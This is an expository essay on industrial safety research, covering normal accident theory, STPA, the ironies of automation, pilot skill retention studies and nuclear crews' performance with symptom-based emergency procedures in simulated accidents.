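In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the same accidents and near misses in the United States' nuclear weapons system. Perrow, who had a stake in the result because one of the theories was his, writes that Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate. Sagan also added two organisational causes that Perrow had underplayed. People in a confusing situation can consider only some of the possibilities, and groups within an organisation protect their own interests. Those interests made training ineffective and often stopped people from learning from accidents.

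Sagan later argued that backups can do more harm than good. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

Near misses are ambiguous evidence, however. No accident with an American nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion. A believer in high reliability can say that the safeguards worked each time, while a follower of Perrow can say it was luck. Deciding between them would require estimating how close each incident came to disaster, which depends on the knowledge of unexpected interactions that Perrow argued is hard to get.

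Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, attacked the theory more directly in papers of 1999 and 2001. He argued that nobody had defined how to measure complexity or coupling, so an analyst who already knows that a system had a baffling accident can easily classify it as complex and tightly coupled. He also argued that the theory fits very few accidents, and that even Three Mile Island was not one of them, since management failures explain it well enough.

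Perrow concedes much of the second point. Accidents in which a component fails in a comprehensible way are vastly more common, and he does not count the Challenger shuttle, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez as system accidents. In all four, people made large, avoidable mistakes. Hopkins has a strong case on Three Mile Island. Besides the lost warnings, a shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The company had also failed for 18 months to fix the water-treatment equipment that probably triggered the accident.

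Perrow replies that the company had not tried very hard, but that an accident would have come eventually even if it had. This is difficult to test because the theory does not give a rate of accidents. If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting its core in a given year, four hundred reactors running for fifty years have an 86 percent chance of at least one meltdown. If the annual chance is 1 in a million, the figure is 2 percent. An accident is "inevitable" in the long run at either rate, but the higher rate is a reason to consider closing the plants and the lower one may not be.

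Counting deaths does not show how often a disaster was possible. After a chemical leak killed thousands in Bhopal, the US government found that 17 releases in the United States over 20 years had the same catastrophic potential. The other conditions for a disaster, such as the wind direction and a population nearby, had not been present.

Perrow advises abandoning the most dangerous systems, scaling them back, or redesigning them to be more linear and loosely coupled. Dulac and colleagues call the theory too pessimistic, saying that Perrow considers no engineering remedy except redundancy. They list others, such as replacing hazardous materials and removing unnecessary complexity. Their criticism is unfair to the encyclopedia article, which notes that almost all of the systems that began as complex and tightly coupled later became more linear or more loosely coupled. The two sides mostly disagree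 about how much such redesigns can improve safety at an acceptable cost.

### Accidents as a mismatch between model and process

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a theory that engineers could use while designing a system. She started with the problems of explaining an accident as a chain of events. Investigators can always trace the chain one step further back, and they often stop when they find someone to blame. Such explanations also suit accidents in which something breaks, but Leveson thinks accidents in which nothing breaks are becoming more common.

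One of Leveson's examples is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the catalyst and the cooling water. The programmers had followed an instruction to make the computer leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred. A signal indicated low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at a low flow, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. The computer had met its specification. Leaving the controls alone is sensible while a plant is running steadily, but the people who wrote the rule had not considered a fault in the middle of a change.

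Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Every controller, human or computer, acts on a process model, which represents the current state of the process and how that state is expected to change. Feedback keeps the model up to date. An operator's process model is a mental model, and a computer's may be only a few stored variables. Many accidents happen when the model no longer matches the process and the controller does something that would have been right if the model were accurate. Engineers think the Mars Polar Lander was lost this way in 1999, when its software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still above the ground.

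A mismatch can arise because the model was wrong from the start, because the feedback is missing, late or misleading, or because the process has changed. Three Mile Island had all of these. The crew had learned to treat the pressurizer level as a measure of the water in the system, the light gave misleading feedback about the valve, and the slow leak had changed what a hot drain pipe meant. (Operators also need practice to keep a model accurate, and automation can take that practice away, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983.)

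This account explains the accident with fewer assumptions than Perrow's, since it does not require several failures or any particular degree of complexity. But it is hard to refute, because after almost any accident an investigator can find something that a controller did not know. Its value therefore depends on whether engineers can find the mismatches before an accident.

### How STPA looks for mismatches

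Leveson's method for doing so is called STPA, short for system-theoretic process analysis. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as a core without enough water. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends each command and what feedback comes back. For each command they ask in what circumstances it would be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Applied to the emergency water at Three Mile Island, the questions might produce this:

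| Way in which the command can be unsafe | Example for the emergency water |
| --- | --- |
| Not given | The pumps stay off while the system is losing water |
| Given when it should not be | The pumps run when the system is already full |
| Given at the wrong time | The pumps start after the core is exposed |
| Stopped too soon | The crew cut the flow while water is still escaping |

The last step is to work backwards from each entry to the reasons a controller might do it. Operators would cut the flow too soon if a high pressurizer level made them believe the system was full, so the analysts ask what else could raise the level. One answer is steam forming in the core. Operators would also fail to look for a leak if the light made them believe the relief valve was shut, and the wiring diagram shows that the light does not depend on the valve's position.

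The analysts do not need to know why the valve might stick. Dirt, wear and a bent stem all lead to the same false belief, and a sensor on the valve itself would correct it in every case. The method saves work mainly by grouping a very large number of possible events according to the mistaken belief they would produce.

A worked example with a known answer cannot show how many mismatches real analysts would miss. An analyst could find the fault in the light from a diagram alone, but would have to think of steam in the core to find the fault in the level gauge. According to Perrow, the plant's designers had not imagined that steam could make the readings misleading. The engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had at least asked about the combination, so the result would have depended on who did the analysis.

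### Harel's objection

In *STPD* (2026), Avi Harel, a human factors specialist, argues that the method still assumes engineers can largely identify the hazardous scenarios at design time. Harel thinks this no longer holds for systems whose surroundings keep changing, whose AI components alter their behaviour, and whose many controllers may each understand the situation differently. Harel adds that large systems have too many possible states to analyse exhaustively, and that the number of potentially unsafe commands also rises quickly.

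Ten commands and four questions make 40 cases. If the answers depend on twenty on/off conditions, and analysts check every combination, there are about 42 million. But most of the conditions don't matter to a given command. For the emergency water, the main conditions are whether the system is losing water and whether it is full, which gives four combinations for each question. However, when analysts leave out the conditions that don't seem to matter, they will also leave out any link that nobody knows about.

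One of Harel's own examples is weaker evidence against STPA than it may seem. Near Kandahar in 2001, someone replaced the battery in a GPS unit that held the coordinates of a Taliban target. The unit reset and replaced those coordinates with its own position. No component had malfunctioned, and an analyst might never have thought of a mid-mission battery change. But STPA directs analysts to look for mismatches between belief and fact, such as a soldier wrongly believing that the stored coordinates are the target's. Asking what can change those coordinates could have led analysts to the reset.

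A second reply is that a safeguard can work without a list of everything that could cause an accident. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way it could sink. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island were such a safeguard, but the crew overrode them. The reply therefore holds only if analysts also consider why people might turn the safeguard off.

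Harel's alternative also relies on work at design time, when engineers define a limited number of operating scenarios, each with its permitted states and transitions. While the system runs, every component refers to the same explicit scenario, and software checks that the components' states are consistent with it. If the system cannot confidently match the situation to a scenario, it enters a safe mode that allows only conservative actions. Engineers therefore list normal situations instead of dangerous ones, which probably makes the list shorter, and the system treats everything else as a warning.

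Harel cites Three Mile Island in support, and the check might well have helped there. A high level with low pressure matched nothing the crew had seen in the plant or the simulator, so software could have flagged the combination without knowing its cause. Defining a safe mode would have been harder, because the reactor had shut itself down within eight seconds and still needed cooling. Somebody would have had to decide in advance whether the conservative action was to keep adding water or to hold back, and the operators' training at the time warned them against adding too much. After the accident, the nuclear industry rewrote its emergency procedures so that crews could respond to symptoms before they had found the cause.

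## How automation removes the practice that builds understanding, from 1983

Operators can lose their knowledge of a system, even one that has not changed, if automation takes over the work through which they learned about it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial process plants. She also argued that designers who consider operators unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate.

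Automation usually results in supervisory control, in which the automation controls the system directly while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Bainbridge thought that automation made people worse at noticing when something is wrong and at taking over.

### What operators lose when they stop controlling

An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that a skilled operator who has spent a long time watching automation may perform like a beginner again, because the sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use. If the output starts to swing after they take over, they can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own adjustments. They also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong,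 which calls for more skill than usual.

Knowledge of the process fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge added that operators develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. If they are taught theory in a classroom without practical exercises, they will not understand much of it or remember it. Operators who lose this knowledge are less able to improvise.

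The loss may take decades to show. Many of the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported concern that the new systems relied on skills that later generations would not have. Suppose operators work for thirty years and a plant replaces them at a steady rate. Ten years after the plant automates, two-thirds of its operators still have manual experience, and after thirty years none do. A company that tested its staff soon after automating would miss most of the effect.

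Operators also need a picture of what the plant is currently doing. It consists more of predictions and decisions for later use than of raw readings, and it takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

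Barry Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) describes an accident on the cruise ship Crown Princess that he helped the US National Transportation Safety Board investigate. The captain and the staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander. They raised the limit on its steering to silence the alarms, then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. When the turns grew sharper, the second mate switched to manual steering, as operators are supposed to do, and made the swings worse. The ship heeled over by 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. The second mate may have been out of practice, but he also didn't know about the settings, so the accident is better evidence that operators struggle when they take over without knowing the system's current state than that their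 skills fade.

### Watching for a fault that rarely comes

Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that alarms have to monitor the display instead, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Staging failures to keep operators alert makes them stop trusting the automation, because it seems to fail often.

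Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank needs 60 litres of water a minute, and a controller holds the level steady with a valve that can supply 100. A leak starts and grows each hour by 5 litres a minute. The controller keeps opening the valve further, so the level stays on target for eight hours. By then the leak has reached 40 litres a minute and the valve is fully open, so the level starts to fall. An operator controlling the valve by hand would have noticed that the tank needed more and more water. Bainbridge wanted automation to detect such unusual adjustments, and to fail obviously instead of gradually.

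In 1985 a Boeing 747 bound for San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder against the uneven thrust. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. According to Strauch, the aircraft was seconds from hitting the water when the force of the dive pulled out the landing gear, which slowed it enough for the pilots to recover. Investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring the instruments and thought flying by hand as soon as the engine failed would probably have prevented the accident.

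Checking the automation's decisions is harder still. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, consider more factors and apply the criteria more precisely. The operator can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when the company had installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. That is too strong for some systems, because people can sometimes recognise a bad result without understanding the calculation behind it. A passenger can see that a car is heading for a wall without knowing how its software steers. But an operator who disagrees with a less obvious decision needs to trace the reasoning, so Bainbridge suggested that computers might have to work at a speed and by methods that people can follow, even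 if this is less efficient.

### What an unanticipated event demands

In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen published *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, which divides operators' behaviour into three kinds and illustrates them with a flow meter.

| Behaviour | What guides it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill-based | Practised movements that need little conscious attention | The operator keeps adjusting the flow to hold the needle at its target |
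| Rule-based | A remembered rule or a written procedure | The valve is shut but the meter shows a flow, so the operator recalibrates the meter |
| Knowledge-based | A goal, and a mental model for testing possible plans | The meter still shows a flow after recalibration, so the operator considers whether there is a leak |

The reading in the last two rows is the same. At first the operator responds to it with a familiar action, but later has to ask what it means. Rasmussen thought people found this shift difficult. He quoted Craig Faust of the Three Mile Island crew, who told Congress that the crew had been trying to work out which procedure to follow, but that the one they needed "has not been written, in fact".

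Operators usually need knowledge-based behaviour to handle an unanticipated event, though a general rule may cover it. Knowledge-based thinking is slow, and people can attend to only a few parts of a problem at once. They therefore work through it in a chain of simple steps and seldom go back to try a different line of reasoning.

Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) later claimed in *Ecological Interface Design* that unanticipated events were the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. They cite a review of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents, which traced the errors that caused accidents to unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. By contrast, they say, experienced operators can often make up for a badly designed control panel under normal conditions. But a review of accidents leaves out the unanticipated events that operators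 handled well, so it can't show how often operators fail to handle such events. It also doesn't show whether anyone else in the industry had anticipated the situations that led to the accidents, as engineers had before Three Mile Island.

Rasmussen's distinction helps explain why automation can make improvising harder. Engineers can automate routine adjustments and responses that follow clear rules, which leaves operators with the problems that need a mental model. But operators built and corrected that model through the routine work, by seeing how the plant responded to their actions.

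### Training for faults that nobody knows about

Bainbridge wrote that because procedures can't cover everything, companies expect operators to watch for cases the procedures miss and work out what to do. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then "put them in the system to provide intelligence".

Simulators have a similar limit, because programmers can't include a fault that nobody has thought of, and they may not know how the plant would behave during a fault that is predictable but has never happened. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies instead of a specific response to each fault. Instructors can choose a rare fault that the trainees don't know about and have them practise solving it with the information available. She also suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. At one automated plant the operators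 seem to have wanted this, since they switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

Training general strategies works only if practice on one strange fault helps with another. A pipeline accident near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010 shows what can happen if the practice is too narrow. When the pipe burst, alarms went off almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada. The operators thought the alarms meant a column separation, a gap in the liquid that can form where a pipeline crosses hills. They followed the procedure for closing such a gap and raised the pressure, which pumped more oil out through the break. Supervisors who came to help accepted the same explanation. The operators learned of the burst more than 17 hours later, from an employee at the site, and over 800,000 gallons of oil spilled into a river. Strauch reports that the operators' simulator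 training had become routine and had not prepared them to recognise what was happening.

Reliable automation makes training more important, and probably more expensive, because operators get less practice at thinking about the process than those who deal with alarms all day. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

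### Which skills airline pilots keep

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) ran one of the most detailed tests of these claims, reported in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 working airline pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. These included the flight director, a display that shows pilots which control movements to make, and the flight computer that handles navigation. Another pilot sat alongside and did routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

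All 16 had learned to fly and navigate without these aids. Only two still practised, even sometimes, with both the autopilot and flight director off, and none practised navigating without the computer. The table gives some of the results. A missed approach means abandoning a landing and climbing away.

| Task | Significant errors |
| --- | --- |
| **Manual: keeping within 10 knots of the assigned speed** | |
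| Arrival, on autopilot | 4 of 48 |
| Arrival, by hand with the flight director | 11 of 48 |
| Arrival, by hand without it | 7 of 48 |
| Missed approach, by hand with the flight director | 2 of 32 |
| Missed approach, by hand without it | 12 of 32 |
| **Cognitive: navigating without the flight computer** | |
| Reaching a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying where to begin a missed approach | 7 of 16 |
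| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Casner and colleagues concluded that manual skills were mostly intact and that cognitive skills had suffered more. Only one pilot completed the navigation test without an error, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. The pilots still knew how to use the older equipment, since nearly all of them tuned it correctly and reached the beacon, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next. The contrast between manual and cognitive skills is less clear than the conclusion suggests, because the pilots also missed over a third of the speed assignments in the hardest manual test.

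The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns pilots about failed instruments, then made some instruments fail. When one altimeter began to lag, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five of the 16 did not check it against the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Half set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures, which would make it the kind of specific training that Bainbridge thought inadequate.

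About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. The correlations fit this idea, but they would also appear if some pilots were generally less attentive.

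The study tested the pilots only once, so it can't show how much they had forgotten. In a 1971 experiment described by Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and related mental skills had deteriorated significantly. Together, the two studies suggest that Bainbridge was right about cognitive skills but too pessimistic about well-learned manual ones.

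### Does more automation make failures worse?

If Bainbridge is right, people should cope worse with failures as automation does more of the work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In their combined analysis of 18 experiments, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people performed worse when the automation failed and knew less about what was going on. They acknowledge that few of the experiments used professional operators in realistic settings. Laboratory sessions are also too short for years of experience to fade, so the results probably reflect attention and awareness of the current situation more than long-term knowledge.

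*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) found no lumberjack effect among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. The operators used a computerised system that could be set to carry out different amounts of a test procedure for them. With more automation, they handled a faulty valve no worse and their awareness of the situation seemed to improve, although their own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve had failed but the automation had not, that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered instead of what the readings were, and that there may have been too few crews to detect a difference. The objection that the automation never failed is fair, but it also limits what the laboratory results can show. Operators often face plant faults while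 their automation still works, and in this test more automation did no measurable harm in such a case.

Bainbridge herself cited evidence that automation can help people think in an emergency. In a 1981 study, pilots whose aircraft had a serious fault reported planning in more depth with the autopilot on, presumably because they did not also have to fly. When the problem was in the conditions outside, which the autopilot could handle, they reported planning less with it on.

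She also cited a preliminary 1979 study of control-room work, in which Ekkers and colleagues found that operators of more complex processes tended to report less stress, lower workload and better health. So did operators who had coherent information and a process that was easy to control, whether by hand or through good automation. Operators reported more stress where the process changed fast. These correlations with how operators felt don't show how well they understood the plant, but they do suggest that complexity need not overwhelm operators who have clear information and effective controls.

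### Why the problem has lasted

Strauch argues that Bainbridge's ironies will remain as long as no system is free of faults, because the public and regulators will want people there to deal with them. Designers have also kept adding functions faster than companies train people to use them, partly because training costs money and earns none. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that pilots often taught themselves to use their automation during ordinary flights. (What pilots know about their flight computers, and how they train for surprises, has a literature of its own.)

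Automation can also hide weak skills that it did not cause. The captain of a small airliner that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two qualifying flight tests before passing each on the second attempt. Strauch writes that he usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. The autopilot did not control airspeed, and in cloud and snow he let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled. A company that sees only smooth approaches can't tell a skilled pilot from a weak one. Poor performance without automation therefore does not prove that automation eroded a pilot's skills.

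Yet airline accidents have become rarer. Strauch notes that the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year when Bainbridge wrote, but by 2017 had gone four years without a fatal one. He credits more reliable equipment, better procedures and training, and systems that warn pilots of mountains and other aircraft. Pilots may still have lost some skills that they now need less often.

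In *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), Hollnagel and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argue that engineers treat people as unreliable machine parts and use training, procedures and automation to make them behave more uniformly. But real work always differs from what designers and managers imagine, and people close the gap by varying what they do. In one hospital, anaesthetic teams needed an elaborate setup before each operation to make a new monitoring system show rapid changes in blood pressure, and they came to call the result the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker add that Bainbridge never explicitly challenged the assumption that a machine can replace a person without changing the rest of the system, though much of her paper describes such changes.

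On this view, automation and strict procedures take away operators' everyday adjustments as well as their manual control, and operators may need practice at adjusting to improvise later. However, variation in how operators work can do harm, as it did when the Three Mile Island crew cut the flow of emergency cooling water. Hollnagel and Dekker want organisations to keep variation "within acceptable limits", but in an unanticipated event perhaps nobody knows where those limits are.

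## Emergency procedures tested on nuclear plant crews, 1979 to 1994

Before 1979, the operators of a nuclear plant had to diagnose an accident before they could choose a procedure for it. Engineers call such procedures event-based. One covered a ruptured tube, for example, and another a broken pipe, so a crew with the wrong diagnosis would carry out the wrong procedure. Even a correct diagnosis didn't help much if the equipment that the procedure relied on was unavailable (Lochbaum, 2016, *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*). The old procedures were also wordy and hard to follow. According to *Training recommendations for ERG-based emergency operating procedures*, a conference paper about their replacements, the person in charge might not even open them in an accident.

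Event-based procedures suited accidents with a single cause. Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues (1994), in *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making*, write that utilities once planned for single failures. After Three Mile Island, the industry realized that multiple failures occurred together more often than people had believed. Nobody could write a separate procedure for every combination of faults.

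The symptom-based procedures that plants introduced after the accident start from the plant's condition instead. If the steam generators, where the reactor's heat boils the feedwater, run short of water, the crew tries to get water into them, whatever caused the shortage. The same response then works for many faults and combinations of faults. Crews also watch a few critical safety functions, such as core cooling, and rate each one on a scale from green to red. If a function is rated red, they follow a procedure for restoring it.

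The steps come in two columns. The left gives a condition to check, and the right gives the action to take if the plant doesn't meet it, which is often to switch to a different procedure. Diagnosis is still needed because there are separate instructions for a coolant leak inside the reactor's containment building, a leak outside it and a ruptured tube, but a series of checks now leads the crew to one of them. The procedure writers did much of the diagnosing in advance, and they had to assume which symptoms would appear and in what order.

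### Thirty-eight simulated emergencies

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, investigated whether crews with these procedures only had to read the steps, find the right gauges and work the right controls, or whether they also needed situation assessment and had to plan responses to anything the steps left out. Situation assessment means building an explanation of how the plant is behaving.

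The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid for the study, and two plants agreed to run it on their training simulators. Up to 11 crews from each plant took part, including all those then working shifts, and each crew had four or five members. The crews faced a leak of reactor coolant and a loss of feedwater. Each plant ran its own version of both emergencies, making four scenarios, and the study produced 38 usable runs. The researchers used videotapes to identify everything the crews did or said that no procedure step called for.

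The researchers designed the emergencies to be difficult, and timed the coolant leaks so that the procedures would leave gaps.

### A leak that led to the wrong procedure

At the first plant, reactor coolant leaked through two valves into a cooling system with pipes built for much lower pressure. A relief valve in that system released the water into a tank inside the containment building. After about three minutes the tank burst and set off radiation alarms there. About two minutes later a low-pressure pipe broke in the auxiliary building, outside the containment, and spilled 2,000 gallons a minute onto the floor.

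Radiation in the containment building strongly suggests that coolant is leaking directly into it, so the checks sent the crews to the procedure for that kind of leak. The plant also had a procedure for leaks into the low-pressure system, but no step in the procedure they were using led to it. Eventually they reached a step that required them to find and isolate the leak, with no instructions for doing so.

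Eight of the 11 crews worked out that a single leak explained the symptoms in both buildings. Two crews thought there were two separate leaks, and one knew only that something was wrong with the low-pressure system. The grading was lenient in that crews got full credit for blaming backflow through a different set of valves, an explanation the instructors considered at least as plausible as the fault the researchers had programmed. Five of the eight gave only this explanation. Seven of the 11 crews mentioned the two valves that were leaking, but most dismissed them because the plant normally keeps those valves shut with their power disconnected, and only two crews had anyone check them.

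An alarm for high pressure in the low-pressure system went off among many others shortly before the reactor shut down. Five crews noticed it, and four of them soon identified a problem in that system. Of the six crews that missed it, four found the problem only after an instructor, playing a worker in the auxiliary building, phoned them with the answer or a strong clue.

One crew found the cause after missing the alarm and without the phone call. To work out what had filled the burst tank, they checked the plant's drawings for pipes that led into it. They first suspected a leak past the seals of the main pumps and closed some valves to test the idea, but the pressure kept falling. The supervising operator, who reads out the procedure and directs the others, then asked what the alarm printer had recorded before the shutdown. The printout showed the missed alarm, and about 40 minutes after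 the shutdown a colleague suggested that water was flowing backwards through the low-pressure system.

The crew could stop such a flow by closing one more valve, but this would disable part of the emergency cooling in the middle of a coolant leak. They reasoned that they could do without that part, because its pump was too weak to push water into the reactor at the current pressure. The shift supervisor went to call the manager on duty before anyone touched the valve. The procedure covered none of this, and the crew could not have done it without a good mental model of how the pipes connected and what the pump could do.

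Ten of the 11 crews considered isolating the affected part of the low-pressure system. Each time, a crew member suggested it based on their own assessment rather than a step in the procedure. Six crews did it immediately. Of the four that waited, three did so because they had no written guidance for it, and the other wanted to check first that the duplicate equipment was working.

Five crews started with an implausible explanation, and three of them later replaced it with a better one. In all three, the better explanation came from someone other than the person who had proposed the first. At Three Mile Island the useful suggestion may have come from a newcomer, but these people had been in the room all along, so a crew may not need outsiders to correct a bad explanation.

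### "Stable or increasing"

In one step of the leak procedure, the crew had to check whether the pressure in all the steam generators was "stable or increasing". If it was not, they had to go back to step 1. The check was meant to detect a steam generator that was leaking steam or feedwater, which would make its pressure fall. But the pressure also falls when the crew is cooling the plant, as these crews were. A crew that took the words literally could therefore repeat the same steps for as long as the cooling lasted.

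Six of the 11 crews had falling pressure when they reached the check, and five of those six treated it as stable. At the second plant, four of six crews did the same. Their training allowed this, since they had been taught to count a fall as "stable" if their own actions were causing it. But to apply the rule, they had to know why the pressure was falling.

In one crew, the supervising operator said that answering "no" to whether the pressure was stable would put them in a "do loop", a programmer's term for instructions that repeat. The crew listed two known reasons for the fall in pressure: cold emergency water was entering the reactor, and feedwater was entering the steam generators at the maximum rate. They saw no sign of a leaking steam generator, agreed to call the pressure stable and moved on. Their reasoning was sound, but the supervising operator had said which answer would be more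 useful before they checked whether it was true. If a steam generator had also been leaking, the crew could have missed it by reasoning the same way.

### A procedure that crews could not reach

At the second plant, the low-pressure system leaked in turn through a heat exchanger, putting radioactive water into the system that cools the plant's other equipment. The researchers also suppressed the alarm for high pressure. They analysed nine crews and left out two in which at least three members knew about the exercise.

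This plant's leak procedure had a step that led to the right instructions if there was radiation in the auxiliary building. Six crews reached the step before the radiation had appeared there, and the rules gave them no reason to go back to it later. Two others had already switched to a different procedure and never saw the step. Only one crew reached it when the radiation was present. A crew could miss the instructions it needed by working through the earlier steps too quickly.

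All nine crews still found the problem in the low-pressure system. Five realised early that this was not an ordinary leak into the containment building, because the reactor was losing pressure fast but humidity and pressure in the building had not risen as much as they expected. They could notice the missing symptom only because their mental model of the plant led them to expect it. Seven crews isolated the affected equipment, five of them on their own judgement. Three crews opened the unreachable procedure anyway and used it for guidance.

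The leak through the heat exchanger was harder to trace. Five of the nine crews identified it, one because an instructor told them. Another crew never tried to isolate the heat exchanger, although a written step called for it. The supervising operator had heard that the equipment was out of service and assumed somebody had already isolated it.

One crew got caught in a loop between two procedures. Rising pressure led them from the leak procedure to a second one, for shutting down emergency pumps. With the pumps off, the pressure fell, and a check in the second procedure sent them back to the start of the first, where they turned the pumps on again and the pressure rose. Each procedure made sense alone, but together they could have kept the crew repeating these steps indefinitely. The crew's technical advisor proposed leaving a pump off, so that the pressure would be falling at the next check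 and they could continue through the leak procedure. An expert on the guidelines later suggested that restarting the pumps and refusing to switch procedures a second time would have been better, though this too meant departing from the written procedures.

Searching for a leak also takes time away from cooling the plant. Across both plants, six crews split up, with some members searching while the others carried on with the steps. These crews reached the cooldown procedure in 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for ten crews that alternated between the two jobs. Since the crews organised themselves, some of this difference may be because better crews were more likely to split up.

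### Losing the heat sink

In the other emergency, all feedwater to the steam generators stopped, so the reactor lost its normal outlet for heat. To restore it, the crews had to lower the reactor's pressure by briefly opening the pressurizer's relief valve. They also had to block the automatic start of safety injection, in which emergency pumps add water to the reactor. The relief valve then leaked although its indicator showed it closed, much as at Three Mile Island, and the procedure did not help the crews find this second fault.

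The leak was hard to spot because the crews were also cooling the plant. Water shrinks as it cools, so the pressure and the water level in the pressurizer would have fallen even without a leak. Later the level rose while the pressure kept falling, which cooling could not explain. At the first plant, five of the eight crews recognised a leak. One of them closed the backup valve within about five minutes of noticing the rising level, before the tank that collected the leaking steam burst. Another crew saw the same readings and the burst tank but never connected them, and its supervising operator spoke of "something we can't account for".

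The crews at this plant could also have started safety injection by hand. A caution in the procedure stated that this might be necessary "if conditions degrade". Six crews discussed it, and four decided against it because they could find no instruction to do it. None of them mentioned the caution in these discussions. In the debriefing, six of the eight crews said they believed they had to wait for an explicit threshold, such as a water level reading below 40 percent in the reactor vessel.

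Waiting may have been the right choice, because safety injection would have improved conditions in the reactor but could have delayed the return of the feedwater. Roth and colleagues found few signs that the crews weighed these effects, and most crews did not realise that the decision was theirs. At the second plant, nine of the ten crews read the caution aloud, and some thought that a low level in the pressurizer was bad enough to consider acting on it. A vague phrase had left room for judgement, and crews at the two plants understood it differently.

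The second plant's crews did get feedwater back, by an unusual route. They then had to return to an earlier procedure with steps that would undo the repair. All eight crews that went through it refused to close the feedwater valves. "We opened them intentionally, I am not going to close them again", one supervising operator said. The guidelines' writers had foreseen the problem and noted in the background documents that crews would need judgement here, but they had not written a step to solve it.

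Another step required safety injection if the pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. Seven crews reached it with the pressure too low, and all decided that their own cooling was responsible and skipped the step. Five were right, but the other two had a leaking relief valve and needed the injection. If all seven had followed the step, two would have been right and five would have added water they did not need, at the risk of losing the feedwater again. In one of the two mistaken crews, most members knew about the exercise and were only feeding information to the supervising operator, so that case is weak evidence of how a full crew would have done.

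### How many crews failed?

Roth and colleagues conclude that about 10 percent of the crews in each scenario had difficulty finding the problem and dealing with it. This figure counts the one crew in each scenario that clearly did worst. The results are less reassuring if success requires a full diagnosis.

| Emergency | Crews that faced the fault | What a full diagnosis required | Crews that reached it |
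| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coolant leak, burst pipe | 11 | One leak that explains the symptoms in both buildings | 8 |
| Coolant leak, broken heat exchanger | 9 | The source of the second leak | 5 |
| Heat sink lost, feedwater not recovered | 8 | The leak from the pressurizer | 5 |
| Heat sink lost, feedwater recovered | 7 | The leaking relief valve | 5 |

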